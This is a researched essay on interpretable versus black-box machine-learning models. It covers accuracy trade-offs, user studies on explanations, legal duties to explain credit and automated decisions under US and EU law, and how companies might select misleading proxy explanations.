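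Much of the apparent conflict between this claim and the results from those 90 datasets comes from the definition of "interpretable". Rudin and colleagues call a model interpretable if it obeys constraints that make it easier to understand in its own field, and such a model need not be tiny. They accept that there is "almost always" a trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, particularly for extremely small models, and a limit of seven elements requires extreme sparsity. Both groups could therefore agree that a seven-rule list usually loses a little accuracy, and that a larger model like the one for FICO may lose none.

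The same difference in meaning affects their disagreement about images. Candelon and his co-authors concede that black boxes may be superior there, while Rudin and her colleagues maintain that researchers have built interpretable neural networks for vision without losing accuracy, even on the hardest benchmarks. Some of these networks compare new images with past cases. Such a network might classify a bird by matching its beak and wing to patches of training photographs. It can show the user those patches, so the user can see that the network relied on the bird and not on the branch behind it.

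But the network still calculates how similar two patches are with a very large number of weights that nobody can follow. Rudin and her colleagues distinguish between models that people can understand fully and models they can understand only in part, and they often prefer the first kind. By the essay's definition, a network that shows its comparisons is still a black box, though a more informative one. A hospital could reasonably prefer it to an ordinary network of equal accuracy, but a doctor couldn't work through its calculation the way a clerk works through a list of rules.

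The case that transparent models can match the accuracy of opaque ones is weaker for text. The networks that Rudin and her colleagues cite as losing no accuracy are for vision, and most of them choose from a fixed set of labels. A chatbot has to produce whole paragraphs on almost any subject, and the leading chatbots of 2026 are all enormous neural networks. The theory of many good models offers little support here because it depends on simple models performing nearly as well as the best ones, and nobody has a simple model, such as a short list of rules, that can write a competent letter.

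## What users and the law require of an explanation

Besides their argument about accuracy, Candelon and his co-authors expect people to trust a readable model more and use it better, and they say that some laws leave a company no choice but to use one.

### Do people use a readable model better?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four online experiments in which 3,800 ordinary Americans estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions from a linear formula, but some people also saw the formula's weights. In most of the experiments, the model had two inputs for some people (bathrooms and floor area) and eight for others. The two-input version with visible weights is a white box that added $350,000 for each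 bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

People who saw this version were much better at guessing what the model would predict, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box. Doing so would have helped them, because their own estimates were worse than the model's on average. In the first experiment, they reported a quarter of a point more confidence in the model on a five-point scale, but that difference didn't show in their estimates or recur in the second experiment.

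The results on catching errors are harder to reconcile with the essay's argument. The researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the formula badly overprices. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, even though the cause, $350,000 per bathroom, was on their screen. The researchers suspect that the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, the difference essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. There was also no difference in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. A bank could likewise have loan officers judge an application before they see the model's output.

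Readability did help the researchers themselves find the formula's weakness. They noticed it by looking at the weight on bathrooms, which they say would have been harder with a black box. That supports the essay's claim that developers can more easily improve a model they understand. The evidence about users is narrower, since it comes from laypeople and a single pricing task. A loan officer who applies the same five rules every day might notice more.

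*It's Just Not That Simple*, a 2022 paper by Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, questions whether people understand simple models better than black boxes. It reports on two surveys, one of 168 people who work in education and one of 168 who work in real estate. The first group saw models that predict which students will fail, and the second saw models that predict which houses will sell for at least $645,000. Each person worked with one readable model, either a decision tree or a linear formula, and one black box, with or without SHAP explanations. Every model came with a list of how much each column mattered overall. Participants had to guess how the model would classify a particular student or house and name the column that mattered most to it.

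Neither task showed a significant difference between readable and black-box models, and participants rated the readable ones as more confusing. People who saw a decision tree often assumed the column at the top was the most important, even when it wasn't.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds because each person did each task only once per model, and some misunderstood the question about the most important column. People may also be able to guess a forest's output from a short list of influential columns without understanding how the forest works, and an applicant who wants to contest a rejection needs more than that. Still, the surveys make it hard to believe that people can understand a tree diagram without further explanation.

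The same study also shows that the accuracy gap between models can depend on how it is measured. On the housing data, the best black box was right 89 percent of the time and the best readable model 88 percent. But the models were meant to choose houses for tax inspectors, who could visit only a quarter of them. Among the quarter that each model ranked highest, 85 percent of the black box's choices were correct, against 78 percent of the readable model's. Over about 5,400 visits, the black box would make roughly 380 more correct choices. On the student data, the two kinds of model tied on this measure. A company that follows the essay's advice and looks for an "insignificant" difference should therefore measure it on the decision it has to make.

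An explanation also doesn't help someone who doesn't look at it. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, had people act as loan officers for a private American lender, with real $10,000 loans at stake. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes the main experiment. An AI system rated one unemployed borrower low risk and another high risk, and participants could choose whether to see the rating and, in many versions, an explanation of it. About 80 percent looked at the ratings, but only about 45 percent looked at the explanations.

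Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI* reports that financial incentives changed what participants wanted to know. Some got a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others got a dollar if the loan was repaid. The second group was more likely to seek the prediction but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation, particularly when it was presented as a check on sensitive characteristics. The gap almost vanished when arbitrary details replaced the borrowers' demographic ones. Participants seem to have suspected that the explanation would make the profitable choice uncomfortable, and they had reason to, because people were more likely to split the loans equally when it showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk.

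Some people pass up explanations for reasons other than guilt. In a second experiment, participants said what they would pay to learn whether a two-year employment gap had caused a borrower's high-risk rating. They then learned privately that the borrower had spent those years in full-time training. This made the explanation more valuable, because a rating based on the gap would now be unreliable. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6 percent, and it rose only after someone explained this reasoning to them.

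Chan's results arguably give a white box one advantage, because a clerk who applies five rules by hand can't avoid seeing them. But that advantage disappears if the bank's software applies the rules and shows only "reject".

### A duty to give reasons

INSEAD Knowledge calls white-box models "the only option" where the law requires organisations to explain their models' decisions, and cites the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as examples. Both laws require a company to tell people something about a decision, but neither requires a readable model, so the company may be able to meet the requirement with a black box.

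Under American law, a lender that turns down an applicant must give specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance, issued two circulars on what this means for complicated models. The earlier one, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms. In the later one, the CFPB (2024) wrote that the duty is the same for every credit decision, whether or not the lender uses a black box. The lender must give the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe the factors it considered. If a model rejects people because of their profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor relates to the decision, so it could name the profession without showing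 how the model weighed it.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Lenders can no longer rely on the regulator's reading of the law, but the withdrawal did not change their statutory duty to give specific reasons.

A bank that uses a black box needs a post hoc explanation to identify the principal reasons, and that explanation may be wrong. O'Shaughnessy (2023) argues that researchers' explanation techniques can be too complex, too uncertain or too restricted for the conditions under which the law operates. But Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess tested several such tools on credit models with the research centre FinRegLab, and Blattner told Stanford Graduate School of Business that they came away "cautiously optimistic", provided a lender picks the right tool. A white box makes it easier to comply, which is a good reason to prefer one, but a lender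 can comply without one if its explanations are accurate.

European law has moved in a similar direction. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR entitles such a person to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. The person has to be able to understand the explanation, so a complicated mathematical formula is not enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result.

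That suggestion is very close to a counterfactual explanation, which a company can produce for a black box. The ruling also means that publishing a model, even a fairly simple one, isn't enough to satisfy the GDPR if the customer can't understand it. When a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides. This right concerns fully automated decisions, so it may not apply to hiring, the essay's example, when an employer's staff really make the choice.

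The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a person makes the final decision. It covers uses that the Act classes as high-risk, including credit scoring and recruitment. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act doesn't prescribe a type of model either. The right was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that classify and regulate high-risk systems to as late as December 2027. The proposal didn't postpone the article on explanations itself, so it is hard to say exactly when applicants can begin to rely on the right.

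The Dutch welfare case is a poor argument for white boxes. If the tool was SyRI, it may well have been a white box already, but one that nobody outside the government could see. Civil society groups sued the state over SyRI in 2018, but the court didn't stop it until 2020. According to the judgment, the government described the model as a simple decision tree but refused to disclose the tree or the risk indicators, partly because people might adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges therefore couldn't check the description.

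### Should the law require readable models?

Existing laws stop short of requiring readable models. Some people want them to go further, while others think that would do harm. Evgeniou had joined this dispute before the essay, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, published in Science in 2021. He, Boris Babic, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued that regulators shouldn't make explanations a general condition for medical AI. They criticized post hoc explanations, which often rely on a surrogate model. Such an explanation may not give the real reasons for a prediction, they wrote, and it can change a lot between two similar patients, so it may leave a doctor with only the feeling of understanding. They wanted regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration to focus on whether a system is safe and effective, with clinical trials where appropriate.

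The philosopher Alex John London makes a broader objection, which also applies to white boxes. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and London thinks patients care more about whether a treatment works than whether their doctor can explain it. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes his conclusion that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits to patients make up for the risk.

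Hatherley and colleagues reply that an accurate prediction helps a patient only if a doctor acts on it. Suppose a black box detects 90 of 100 tumours, but doctors distrust it and act on only 80 percent of its correct warnings. They treat 72 patients. If a readable system detects only 80 tumours but doctors act on 95 percent of its correct warnings, they treat 76. The less accurate system is better here only because of the numbers in the example. Trials would need to test whether doctors respond this way, and the apartment experiments are a reason not to assume that they do.

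Buijsman (2026) makes a related argument in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, with evidence from people who work alongside AI. In one experiment, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. An AI system was right 86 percent of the time, but people who could consult it were right only 53.9 percent, slightly less often than people without it. When the system disagreed with them, they mostly kept their own answer. People can also rely on a system too much. Among 181 professional recruiters, those with an 85 percent accurate system did worse than those with a 75 percent accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

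These studies support Buijsman's point that a system's accuracy doesn't by itself determine how good the final decisions will be, but they don't show that a readable model would have produced better ones. Buijsman doesn't conclude that the law should ban opaque systems from high-risk decisions, and instead proposes giving them a role in which a person can still explain the decision without referring to the system. For example, a radiologist could read a scan first, let a black box point out places to check again, and base the final report on what the radiologist saw.

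There is also an economic argument against strict requirements. In *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022) mathematically modeled two competing firms whose customers differ in how much they care about quality and explanations. In this model, requiring some explanation often improves welfare, but requiring full explanations can leave both firms and customers worse off. One reason is that firms free to offer different levels of explanation can serve different customers and avoid a price war. The result depends on the model's assumptions, and it concerns how much firms explain, not whether they use white boxes.

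Evgeniou's two positions are mostly compatible. Someone can oppose a law requiring explanations of black boxes and still advise companies to use a readable model when it is equally accurate, because a readable model needs no separate explanation. The positions conflict over the essay's advice to build a white-box proxy for a black box, which is the kind of explanation the Science article warned doctors about. A proxy may still be useful to developers looking for faults. But according to the essay, it should also increase trust, and Evgeniou and his earlier co-authors were worried about trust based on an explanation that may be wrong.

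### When the company chooses the explanation

Even an accurate explanation can mislead if the company chooses it. Goethals examines this risk in a thesis chapter co-written with Martens and Evgeniou, two of the essay's authors. The chapter starts from what researchers call the disagreement problem, that one AI decision can have several different explanations. It describes how a provider could exploit this and why it might want to.

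Suppose a bank uses a random forest to reject a loan applicant who would have been approved with $4,000 more income, $2,000 less debt, or an address in another part of town. All three explanations are true, so the bank can choose which to give. It might mention the debt if it sells debt consolidation loans, and it has a reason to leave out the address if it fears a discrimination claim. US law limits this choice by requiring the bank to state the principal reasons, but the bank still picks the method that ranks them.

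A proxy gives the bank the same freedom on a larger scale, because many rule lists can copy a forest almost equally well, just as many models can predict repayment almost equally well. Two lists might each agree with the forest on 92 of 100 applicants, one with a rule about address and the other with rules only about income and job tenure. In *Fairwashing* (2019), Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues showed that a company could search for and find a list that copies a black box closely but makes it look fairer than it is.

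Checking how often a proxy agrees with the black box is necessary but doesn't rule out manipulation. To make its proxy more credible, a bank could commit to a method before seeing the results, or let an outside auditor build the proxy from the black box's decisions. A regulator can also ignore the proxy and compare the black box's outcomes across groups, as New York's regulator did with the Apple Card. A bank that makes its decisions with a white box can still pick the most presentable of several equally accurate rule lists, but it then has to approve and reject people by the rules it shows them.
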